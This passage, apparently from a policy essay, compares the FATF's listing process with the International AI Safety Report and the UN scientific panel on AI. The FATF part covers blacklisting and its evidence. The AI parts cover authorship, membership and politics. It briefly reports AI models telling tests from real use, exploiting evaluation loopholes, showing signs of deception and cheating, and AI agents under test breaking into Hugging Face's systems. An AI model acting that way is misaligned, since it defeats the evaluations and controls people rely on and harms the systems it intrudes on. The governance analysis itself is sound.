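A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve before the FATF considers listing it. If progress is too slow, the FATF draws up an action plan with the country and asks its political leaders to commit to it. Countries working through such a plan go on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. A separate blacklist covers the most serious cases. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and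 North Korea, but for Burma it asks only for stricter checks on customers and transactions.

| | First blacklist (2000–2006) | Current lists |
|---|---|---|
| How a country came under review | FATF members chose it | Poor ratings, a nomination or refusal to take part |
| Standard applied | 25 criteria | Ratings that FATF members also receive |
| Time to improve before listing | About four months in the first round | Normally one year |
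| Could a member be listed? | No | Yes |

South Africa, a member, was on the grey list until October 2025. The FATF can also suspend members, which is its main penalty for them because it has no power to enforce its rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2014), the FATF threatened to suspend Turkey in early 2013 unless Turkey did more to make money laundering a crime.

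Through national laws, the FATF's lists create duties for banks. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British firms must make extra checks on any customer who lives in a blacklisted country and on certain transactions with people or companies there. They must also make sure that their branches in those countries apply equivalent measures. British law refers directly to the FATF's list, so no further decision by the government is necessary. Until 30 June 2026 the automatic duty covered a wider group of high-risk countries. It now covers only the blacklist, so firms have more freedom to judge the risk of a grey-listed country themselves.

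Endorsements from the IMF and the UN also put pressure on governments. The IMF (2023) includes work on money laundering in its regular reviews of members' economies and in its lending programs, so a government that needs a loan may have to discuss its controls with IMF staff. In 2005 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1617, urged all UN members to apply the FATF's recommendations. The request was not binding, but it allowed the FATF to present its rules as more than the preferences of its own members.

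### Whether listing drives money away

The usual explanation for the FATF's influence is that governments fear losing access to foreign money. Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors use a credible list to identify risky countries. They may then restrict access to capital, which gives the listed government a reason to comply. According to a UCLA summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, domestic banks also press their own government for new laws when foreign banks cut their lending. Industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

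Morse tested the financial part of this argument with quarterly data on banks' cross-border liabilities from 2010 to 2015. Her model controlled for fixed differences between countries, trends over time, and economic conditions such as inflation, growth and debt. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in those liabilities. That is larger than the median fall of about 10% between 2007 and 2009, during the Great Recession.

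*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) disputes this account. Many countries lacked data on some of the economic conditions in Morse's model, which reduced the sample from 47 countries and 3,288 quarterly observations to ten countries and 656 observations. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed those variables, the result in the small sample hardly changed. They could then use 2,680 observations, including some from countries that the FATF had never listed.

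| Test of listing and banks' cross-border liabilities | Observations | Estimated coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, repeated | 656 | −0.157 | 0.045 |
| Same sample, without economic variables | 656 | −0.148 | 0.046 |
| Larger sample, without economic variables | 2,680 | −0.029 | 0.019 |
| Missing economic data filled in with estimates | 2,500 | +0.047 | 0.031 |

The model uses the logarithm of liabilities, so a coefficient of −0.029 means a fall of just under 3%. Neither of the last two estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Given its standard error, the estimate in the third row is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. A typical loss of 14% therefore looks much too high, but a small loss remains possible. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no sign that listing reduced foreign investment or World Bank aid.

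They think banks have little use for the lists. A bank has to consult dozens of other lists, some of which conflict, and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. Knowing that a customer comes from a grey-listed country adds little to this information. On this view, governments change their laws because they and nearly everyone around them believe that a listing is costly, and changing the laws strengthens that belief.

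Market pressure could matter more than the study's averages suggest. Governments that would lose most from a listing have the strongest reason to reform before it happens. If the threat alone leads them to reform, they are never listed, and the countries that are listed have less to lose. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes an official who said that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head".

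Whether the fear is accurate matters little to the question of consent. A grey-listed government formally agrees to its action plan because it expects refusal to be worse, so its agreement is poor evidence that it considers the rules fair.

### The complaint of those who had no vote

The rules determine what a bank in Kingston or Port Moresby must ask its customers, yet neither Jamaica nor Papua New Guinea had a vote on them. Voters in either country can remove a government that adopts a bad law, but they have lost much of their control over the matter because the country risks being listed if the new government repeals it. By contrast, even the IPCC's slowest procedures leave a poor country free to ignore the resulting report.

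FATF members had a conflict of interest when they drew up the first blacklist, because they competed with small financial centers for deposits and company registrations. They chose which competitors to review, wrote the reports and voted on them, while their own banks faced no equivalent risk of listing. The current lists use common criteria, but the countries listed have still been overwhelmingly developing ones with limited resources. A country with a weak administration gets poor ratings even if little dirty money passes through it, while a large financial center with well-written laws can handle far more. These priorities seem wrong if the purpose is to reduce laundering.

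Anti-laundering rules may harm people who have nothing to do with laundering. A bank earns little from a charity that sends money to a war zone, or from a company that transfers migrants' wages home, and it risks a penalty if one transfer goes to the wrong person. Closing the account is often the cheapest way to comply, however honest the customer. Bankers call this "de-risking". GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from a coalition of public authorities, banks, technology firms and charities, says that legal uncertainty encourages it. A bank may drop such customers under its own country's rules, whether or not the FATF has listed the receiving country, so the finding that listing hardly affects capital flows does not rule out this harm.

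The FATF can reply that laundering also harms poor countries. Corruption and tax evasion take money from their schools and hospitals, and the money often ends up abroad. A rule that needed every government's consent would also need the consent of governments that profit from secrecy. The founders excluded both those governments and poor countries with no such interest from the drafting, and the first exclusion is easier to defend than the second.

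### More voice, and new criteria for listing

The FATF has conceded part of the argument about listing. In October 2024 it changed the order in which it reviews countries with poor ratings (FATF, 2024). It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion, up from $5 billion. The least developed countries no longer have priority unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and those it does review may get two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expects the change to cut the number of countries with weak administrations on its list by up to half in the new round of evaluations.

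Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, told AML Intelligence, a trade publication, that members that met the criteria would enter the process automatically and have less time to improve than countries with few resources. She called this "holding ourselves accountable". Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, said in the institute's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centers that still enable illicit flows.

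The new criteria have had little time to show results. The FATF adopted the first two reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). By June 2026 it had adopted five more, on Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada and Türkiye, all of them FATF members. Countries with poor ratings still get time to improve, so it is too early to know whether the FATF would list a major financial center. In the first half of 2026 it added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq to the grey list. In October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

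The FATF's membership has widened more slowly than its rules have spread. Russia was on the first blacklist, became a member in 2003 and has been suspended since 2023. Mexico held the presidency until June 2026, and an Indian official became vice-president in July. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended meetings as guests. In February 2026 the FATF agreed on measures to give regional bodies more voice (FATF, 2026), and in June the chairs of these bodies joined a new strategy group, which only advises. Most of the 200 jurisdictions can now comment earlier and more often, but the 40 or so members still make the decisions.

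At the June meeting the FATF (2026) also changed its recommendation on terrorism sanctions so that the sanctions do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid and basic needs. It admitted a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies as an observer, to help keep the rules from cutting poor people off from banking. Both steps respond to the complaint about charities and poor customers. Banks may still not reopen accounts, however, if they would rather avoid a customer than risk a penalty for one mistake.

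### Laws on paper and money in practice

The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but said many of them still had difficulty putting the resulting laws into practice, for example in prosecuting large cross-border cases.

The ratings on the eleven outcomes are supposed to capture this difference, but the threshold for review is lenient. A country would not qualify for review on the basis of these ratings if all eleven were "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, because none would be "low". A country can therefore stay off the grey list without doing well on any outcome, and its absence from the list is weak evidence of how much money criminals launder there.

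The ratings also record evaluators' judgments of how well a system works, and there is no reliable count of laundered money to check them against. GCFFC's summit report says that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations remain small and nobody measures how much crime the rules prevent. Small confiscations alone would not prove that the rules fail, because if they deterred all laundering there would be nothing to confiscate. Field experiments give more direct evidence. Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks around the world as fictitious customers who should have raised suspicion, and found quite low levels of compliance. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders.

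The evidence that listing changes laws is thus much better than the evidence that the laws reduce laundering. One would expect this, because a government under threat of listing can easily pass a law within months, as seven did in 2000. Training investigators and prosecuting well-connected people is much harder, and outsiders can't observe it as easily. Some governments in sub-Saharan Africa have learned to show the FATF what it wants to see while doing little against illicit money.

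The FATF's founders could spread their rules without a treaty because outsiders needed access to their financial systems. The United States, the European Union and Britain hold most of the world's financial power, and a bank in a small country needs partner banks there to move dollars, euros or pounds. A large bank loses little by refusing business from such a country, but losing several large partners could cut the small country off from trade and remittances. The ozone treaty's trade limits exploited a similar imbalance, but its parties also gave developing countries a vote and paid their extra costs. The FATF offered outsiders much less and had less need to, because even the belief that banks would leave was enough to make governments change their laws.

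## The International AI Safety Report: thirty governments advise and one chair decides

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they may cause and how developers can reduce it. The report imposes no duties on anyone. About thirty governments take part, fewer than belong to the FATF, and none of them can require particular wording. Yoshua Bengio leads the writers and has the final say on the text. He is a computer scientist in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

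### Fourteen months to a full report

At the AI summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the attending countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Three months later Britain published the rules, which set deadlines of the second quarter of 2024 for an interim version and the fourth quarter for the full report. The interim version appeared on time in May 2024, and the full report appeared a few weeks late in January 2025.

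| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commission (November 2023) to interim version (May 2024) | 75 experts, including nominees of 30 states, the EU and the UN | 6 months |
| Interim version to first full report (January 2025) | 96 experts, including an OECD nominee for the first time | 8 months |
| First full report to two short updates (October and November 2025) | Independent writers, advised by the panel | 9 and 10 months |
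| First full report to second full report (3 February 2026) | Over 100 experts, including nominees of 29 states, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 12 months |

The writers added the updates because they thought AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the day of the 2026 launch. Writing on the first full report stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, admitted that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. He added a note at the front to remind readers that AI had improved since the writers finished. The chair of the IPCC could not add such a note to an approved summary on his own authority.

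Skipping government approval of the text explains only part of this speed, because the IPCC spends far more time planning its reports than approving the summaries. Bengio can settle the outline and choose the writers himself. Planning for the 2026 report therefore took from February to July 2025, compared with 29 months for the IPCC's current cycle.

The job is also much smaller than the IPCC's. The 2026 report has about 220 pages and about thirty writers, while the IPCC's last full cycle had more than 700 authors. The interim version was quick partly because it was incomplete. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that because time was short, many important issues were "unaddressed or only covered briefly".

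Bengio has promised to keep supporting such reports, according to *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a session at India's AI summit that February. But no third edition or further update seems to have appeared by early December.

### The chair, the panel and the secretariat

The IPCC's practice helped inspire the report's rules, according to a UK government announcement, but they give governments far less power than the IPCC does. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley Park summit may nominate one person to an advisory panel, and the EU, the UN and later the OECD have also sent nominees. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report. He seeks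 consensus among the members and decides himself if they still disagree.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. For the 2026 report, outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organizations, a group of senior researchers and the panel then read a combined draft, and the writers adopted the comments they agreed with.

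Governments have nominated people with very different jobs. For the January 2025 report, Canada sent its chief science adviser, the United States an official of its Commerce Department and Japan a Sony executive. Members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page. This gives governments a little of the familiarity that the IPCC's reviews are meant to produce. But no ministry has to work out a national position on each sentence, so most ministries probably learn less from the process than they would from an IPCC review and feel less responsible for the result.

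The arrangement depends heavily on one man and one country. Britain chose the chair, houses the secretariat and owns the copyright. Bengio wrote that the British government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him. But he has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, a fear that some other leading researchers dismiss. A government that dislikes a finding can blame it on the chair's opinions, which would be harder if that government had approved the text.

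### An Irish objection, printed at the back

Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who worked for his country's science funding agency.

In one note, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers had said the future of AI was open, but thought their language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might lead policymakers to take less notice. In the other note, he asked for later editions to say more about how AI affects information, education and democracy, and about regulation as well as technical remedies. He also wanted a discussion of human rights assessments and called its absence a significant omission.

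When governments objected to figures in the IPCC's Berlin summary in 2014, the figures were cut and ministers lost the information. Seoighe's objection removed nothing and delayed nobody, and readers could compare his view with the text he was criticizing. But nobody has to concede anything to an objector in his position, and Seoighe got only part of what he asked for. The 2026 report has sections on influence and manipulation and on making society more resilient, but it leaves broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments.

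Neither of the full reports has a section of differing views. The panel may have become more united, or its members may have decided that adding a note was not worth the effort. It is also unclear whether a note commits anyone but the nominee. Seoighe's note has "Ireland" in brackets after his name, but panel members give technical feedback and do not negotiate on behalf of governments. A government that wants to distance itself from the whole text has to do so in some other way.

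### The United States drops out

The American government had a nominee on the panel from the beginning. On 4 July 2025 the UK government still listed one, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) listed 30 countries on the panel that November. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted 29, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

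American officials may have objected to the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies four weeks earlier. The general withdrawal seems the likelier explanation, because a nominee who disliked particular passages could have had an objection printed, but outsiders can't be sure without a statement from the US government.

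The decision did not delay publication. Although the American government had stopped advising on the report, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities still helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

If the report had required consensus, the United States could have blocked it or bargained for a milder one. It came out on schedule under Bengio's rules, but without the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. The Montreal Protocol's designers avoided that problem by writing the treaty so that it could not take effect without the largest consumers of CFCs. The same condition would make little sense for an assessment, since the other 29 countries could use the findings even without US endorsement.

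### Gaps in membership, scope and evidence

The guest list at Bletchley Park determined which countries could join the panel. About two thirds of the original thirty were high-income countries, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were African. The list also included China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so rich countries dominated it much less than they did the early FATF. But well over a hundred governments had no nominee, and Pouget and colleagues criticized both the limited set of participants and the narrow scope.

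Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted very few civil society groups. For the full report of January 2025, he asked both for evidence, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu and 19 civil society organizations. The full report still took only eight months. This fits the idea that extra participants add little delay if they only supply evidence and comments, although the writers could also build on the interim version.

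The report's scope has narrowed. The January 2025 report dealt with the risks of general-purpose AI and set aside its benefits, which the writers called "vast". It still had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap in AI research between a few countries and the rest. The 2026 report drops these sections and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. Bengio gave two reasons for the change: careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and a narrower report would complement other work, such as that of the new UN panel, which he also co-chairs.

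The choice is defensible, but it may make the report less relevant to poorer countries. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. A government mainly worried that its people will be left without AI will find less on that subject than in the previous year's report. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lost most of its intended readers in this way.

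The writers also depend heavily on what others publish. They may use papers that have not been peer reviewed, which is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but they can't summarize research that outsiders can't read. Bengio noted in January 2025 that a full assessment of biological and chemical risks is difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. AI companies also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. For the 2026 report, the writers partly made up for the limits of past evidence with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. These are informed guesses about what may happen by 2030, and they do not replace the missing data.

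### Acting too early and waiting too long

These gaps are part of the "evidence dilemma". In January 2025 Bengio and his co-writers warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that if governments waited, a sudden leap in AI's abilities might make it too late to reduce the harm.

Bengio and colleagues went further in 2026, writing that hasty measures could do harm. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at the Indian summit that a badly aimed rule could make citizens think their government had protected them when it had not. The UN panel has since described the same dilemma in its first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

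Waiting makes sense when governments learn quickly and little harm occurs in the meantime. AI may meet neither condition. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. The models also change quickly. By the 2026 report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. After a year of study, a government may know more about last year's models but very little about the ones people are using.

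The January 2025 report describes two arrangements that may ease the dilemma. One is to decide in advance what to do if a warning sign appears, for example to add safeguards once a model passes a test of dangerous knowledge. That shortens the time between evidence and action, but it fails if the test misses the danger. The other is to make developers provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. A lack of evidence then delays the product instead of the rule, which protects the public if the model is dangerous but delays the benefits if it is harmless.

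Some of the evidence appeared in late 2025 and early 2026. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. He also thought that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and stop them, and that policymakers should act next.

### Slow policy after a fast assessment

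Policymakers have moved much more slowly than the scientists. Each of the main reports came out in time for a summit, in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, but none of those summits produced a binding treaty. Bengio did not expect one from Delhi, though he hoped the meeting would help governments coordinate informally. Governments adopted the climate convention two years after the IPCC's first report, but they had set up a committee to negotiate it, and the AI report has no such committee.

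The Paris summit took place in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full report. Its declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, which governments could have written without any assessment. The United States refused to sign even this, and so did Britain, which had commissioned the report. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, the American vice president claimed that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A better assessment of AI's risks would not necessarily answer this objection, which is about the harm rules might do to the industry, whereas Britain in 1984 had at least said what it wanted to find out about acid rain.

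Some binding rules have appeared within countries. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state, and New York has a similar law, according to GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* There is no clear sign that the international report led to either law. California largely made an existing practice mandatory, since twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 without a general requirement to do so. The California law still suits a government short of evidence, because incident reports will provide some. Most risk management was still voluntary when the 2026 report came out.

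Other official uses have been modest. Australia's industry department hosts the reports on its website, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names the Australian panel member and the local organizations that contributed. Teo explained why a small state might care about such work by noting that Singapore builds no aircraft but could not run a major airport without paying attention to how others build and maintain them. She also described a new Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. The harm was already plain, so Singapore hardly needed an assessment of frontier AI to pass that law.

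The report may have had more influence on researchers. In April 2025 scientists met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results. Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing helped plan the meeting. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the January 2025 report, helped coordinate the writing. Scientists from rival countries were able to agree on what to study, but their agreement does not commit their governments to anything.

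At the Delhi session, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, said something was missing between the evidence and the law. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policies and the likely consequences of each, without recommending any. Expert panels did something similar for the ozone treaty when they told governments which chemicals industry could do without. A minister with few advisers would probably find such a list more useful than another chapter on risks. The list would also be harder to leave to one chair, because governments that now let Bengio decide how to describe what AI can do may want a say in which policies he presents.

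## The United Nations scientific panel on AI: a worldwide mandate without government approval of the text

A second assessment by the United Nations, which has 193 member states, could include the many governments that the International AI Safety Report had left out. By the summer of 2024, UN members were negotiating over whether to create one. That August, Pouget and colleagues published a paper advising the UN to write a slow report together with governments and leave a faster one to someone else.

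### A slow report and a fast one

The plan calls for two reports. The UN's would resemble the IPCC's, with scientists and officials producing it together over several years. It would cover AI's benefits as well as many kinds of risk, possibly with a working group for each subject. The other report would come out at least once a year and cover only the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions.

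Pouget and colleagues doubted that the scope of a single report could suit everyone. Many low-income countries, as well as China and France, worry at least as much about missing the economic benefits of AI as about its dangers, so they might not support a report on dangers alone. But a broader report would give governments more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

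Assessing the evidence was another difficulty. Checking unreviewed papers and company data every year takes a large group of skilled people with good contacts in industry. They also need the freedom to publish forecasts, which could easily cause a political dispute if officials helped draft them.

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for the fast report. They wanted one that was competent, independent of any government or company, able to keep working through political disputes, and open to countries worldwide.

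| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, worked directly with the technology, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one. The OECD had long published yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich and aligned with the West, and China could hardly have taken part as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organizations from many countries, avoids most of these rivalries but often raises money project by project.

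Pouget and colleagues advised against giving the fast report to the UN. They expected the UN to have less technical depth than a specialized host and feared that running a political report alongside a scientific one would compromise the scientific report. But they added that if the world could have only one report, a scientific one led by the UN was probably the most practical choice.

The panel that UN members created reports every year and is independent of governments, like the proposed fast report, but it covers the benefits and risks of all civilian AI, like the proposed slow one. Scientists and other experts therefore decide the text of both international assessments of AI, and nobody is writing the report that Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to produce with governments.

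### How the plenary of governments dropped out

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024. In it, they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments and others, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details to later talks. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) dates the first consultation with member states to 17 January 2025.

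The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, wanted a panel much like the IPCC. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq's delegation delivered that March, proposed a plenary of government representatives, leaders elected by member states, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. The bloc argued that the panel needed both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that balancing them required clear roles for states as well as experts.

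Tony Oweke, who had represented the bloc in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer states strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The plenary that the bloc requested in March seems to be more than a "tenuous" link, though the word may fit what the bloc would have accepted later.

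The drafts moved toward the bloc's position and then away from it. The first, dated 19 March, proposed a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly, but the advisers would have served as individuals. The May draft came closest to what the bloc wanted. It added a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year, comment on the panel's work and elect half of the committee that chose the panel's members, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the plenary was removed three weeks later. The Secretary-General would now propose the panel's members and the Assembly would appoint them. By mid-June the G77 and China had said they could not support the text, according to *Final Stretch,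 High Stakes* (2025) by GPD, a human rights group that followed the talks.

The Assembly nevertheless adopted a resolution without a vote on 26 August. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) did not restore the plenary, but it gave developing countries some smaller things missing from the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The panel's co-chairs would brief the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once, and a new paragraph encouraged UN agencies to draw on the panel's work when helping countries build their own AI skills and equipment. The final text also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the draft had only encouraged, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

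Governments choose the panel's members and can tell its co-chairs what they think, but the resolution gives them no right to review a draft or approve a finding. Even the UN's committee on radiation lets governments review its drafts.

The resolution also does not specify how the panel should write its rules of procedure. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of expediency. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides how experts handle conflicts of interest and prepare reports. The omission probably favored the richer states, because without a plenary the experts were the obvious people to write the rules.

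Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be free of influence from technology companies and from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they wanted to draw on many agencies for the secretariat rather than entrust it to the UN's digital technology office. They got only part of this. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* explains that the digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, but does not direct the scientific work.

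One proposal might have given governments a say without giving each of them a veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested an elected council of 40 states above the experts. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. If all 40 states voted, a government that disliked a sentence would have to persuade 26 others, whereas in the IPCC it needs only to keep objecting.

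The weak point was final approval, which needed the same majority if consensus failed. Fourteen states could have held up a report, and a bloc as large as the G77 could have found fourteen votes fairly easily. Still, officials from 40 ministries would have had much more reason to study each draft closely than they do under the actual rules.

### 117 votes to two

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly considered Secretary-General António Guterres's list of 40 names, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favor and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote.

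The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that she objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it would support like-minded nations working together. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list of members, as did Russia and China.

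Six months earlier, the United States had not demanded a vote on the resolution that created the panel. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that it did demand one that same day on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics, so it could have done the same for the panel. Its opposition may have grown since then, or it may have thought a panel without members was not worth contesting.

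Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, welcomed the list and regretted the call for a vote. The bloc had lost the argument over a plenary but still supported the panel, so the lack of government approval of its text had not made the panel unacceptable to developing countries, though it had not yet published anything they might dislike. China's representative wanted capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, to be a "core issue" in the panel's work.

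Britain supported the panel but was worried about the missing rules. Its representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Ukraine also supported the panel in principle but abstained because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov. It said he had close ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

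The Assembly could outvote the United States, Paraguay and Ukraine, any of which could have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule. The panel held its first meeting on 3 March and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Seventeen months to set up, under five to report

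Founding the panel took much longer than writing its first assessment.

| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact (22 September 2024) to resolution (26 August 2025) | UN member states | 338 days |
| Resolution to appointment (12 February 2026) | Three UN bodies, the Secretary-General and the General Assembly | 170 days |
| Appointment to preliminary report (1 July 2026) | 40 experts | 139 days |
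| Preliminary report to first brief (21 September 2026) | 40 experts | 82 days |

The two steps before the appointment took 508 days, more than three and a half times as long as the experts needed for the report. The first 117 of those days passed before member states held their first consultation. An open call in September and October 2025 brought more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and three UN bodies then reviewed them.

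The comparison makes the experts look somewhat faster than they were, because their first report was only preliminary. In its press release, the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a comprehensive one in 2027. Bengio also had recent work to draw on, since he had published the second International AI Safety Report nine days before the Assembly appointed him. And the UN has to create the panel only once, while the reports are due every year. Even so, wide participation in this case delayed the panel's founding but not the drafting of its report, because governments had no part in the drafting.

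The preliminary report is much broader than Bengio's other report. Besides the technology itself, it covers health, education, agriculture, the economy, security, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture, child safety and AI governance. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. According to Brookings, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. On the gap between rich and poor countries, it argued that countries need the ability to influence how others develop AI as well as access to it.

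The panel may also publish short briefs between the yearly reports. The European Union had asked for such briefs in June, in its *EU Statement* (2026), because AI was changing faster than an annual report could follow. It suggested topics such as education, the labor market and children. Brookings expected the first briefs to cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

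The panel's first brief assessed an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, especially as they become more capable.

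No government had to agree to the brief's topic, timing or wording. In the IPCC, member governments decide which reports to write, and they have argued for almost three years over publication dates. The panel is faster, but Oweke points out that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released this one before it had finished editing it.

### Geneva: a meeting that could not decide anything

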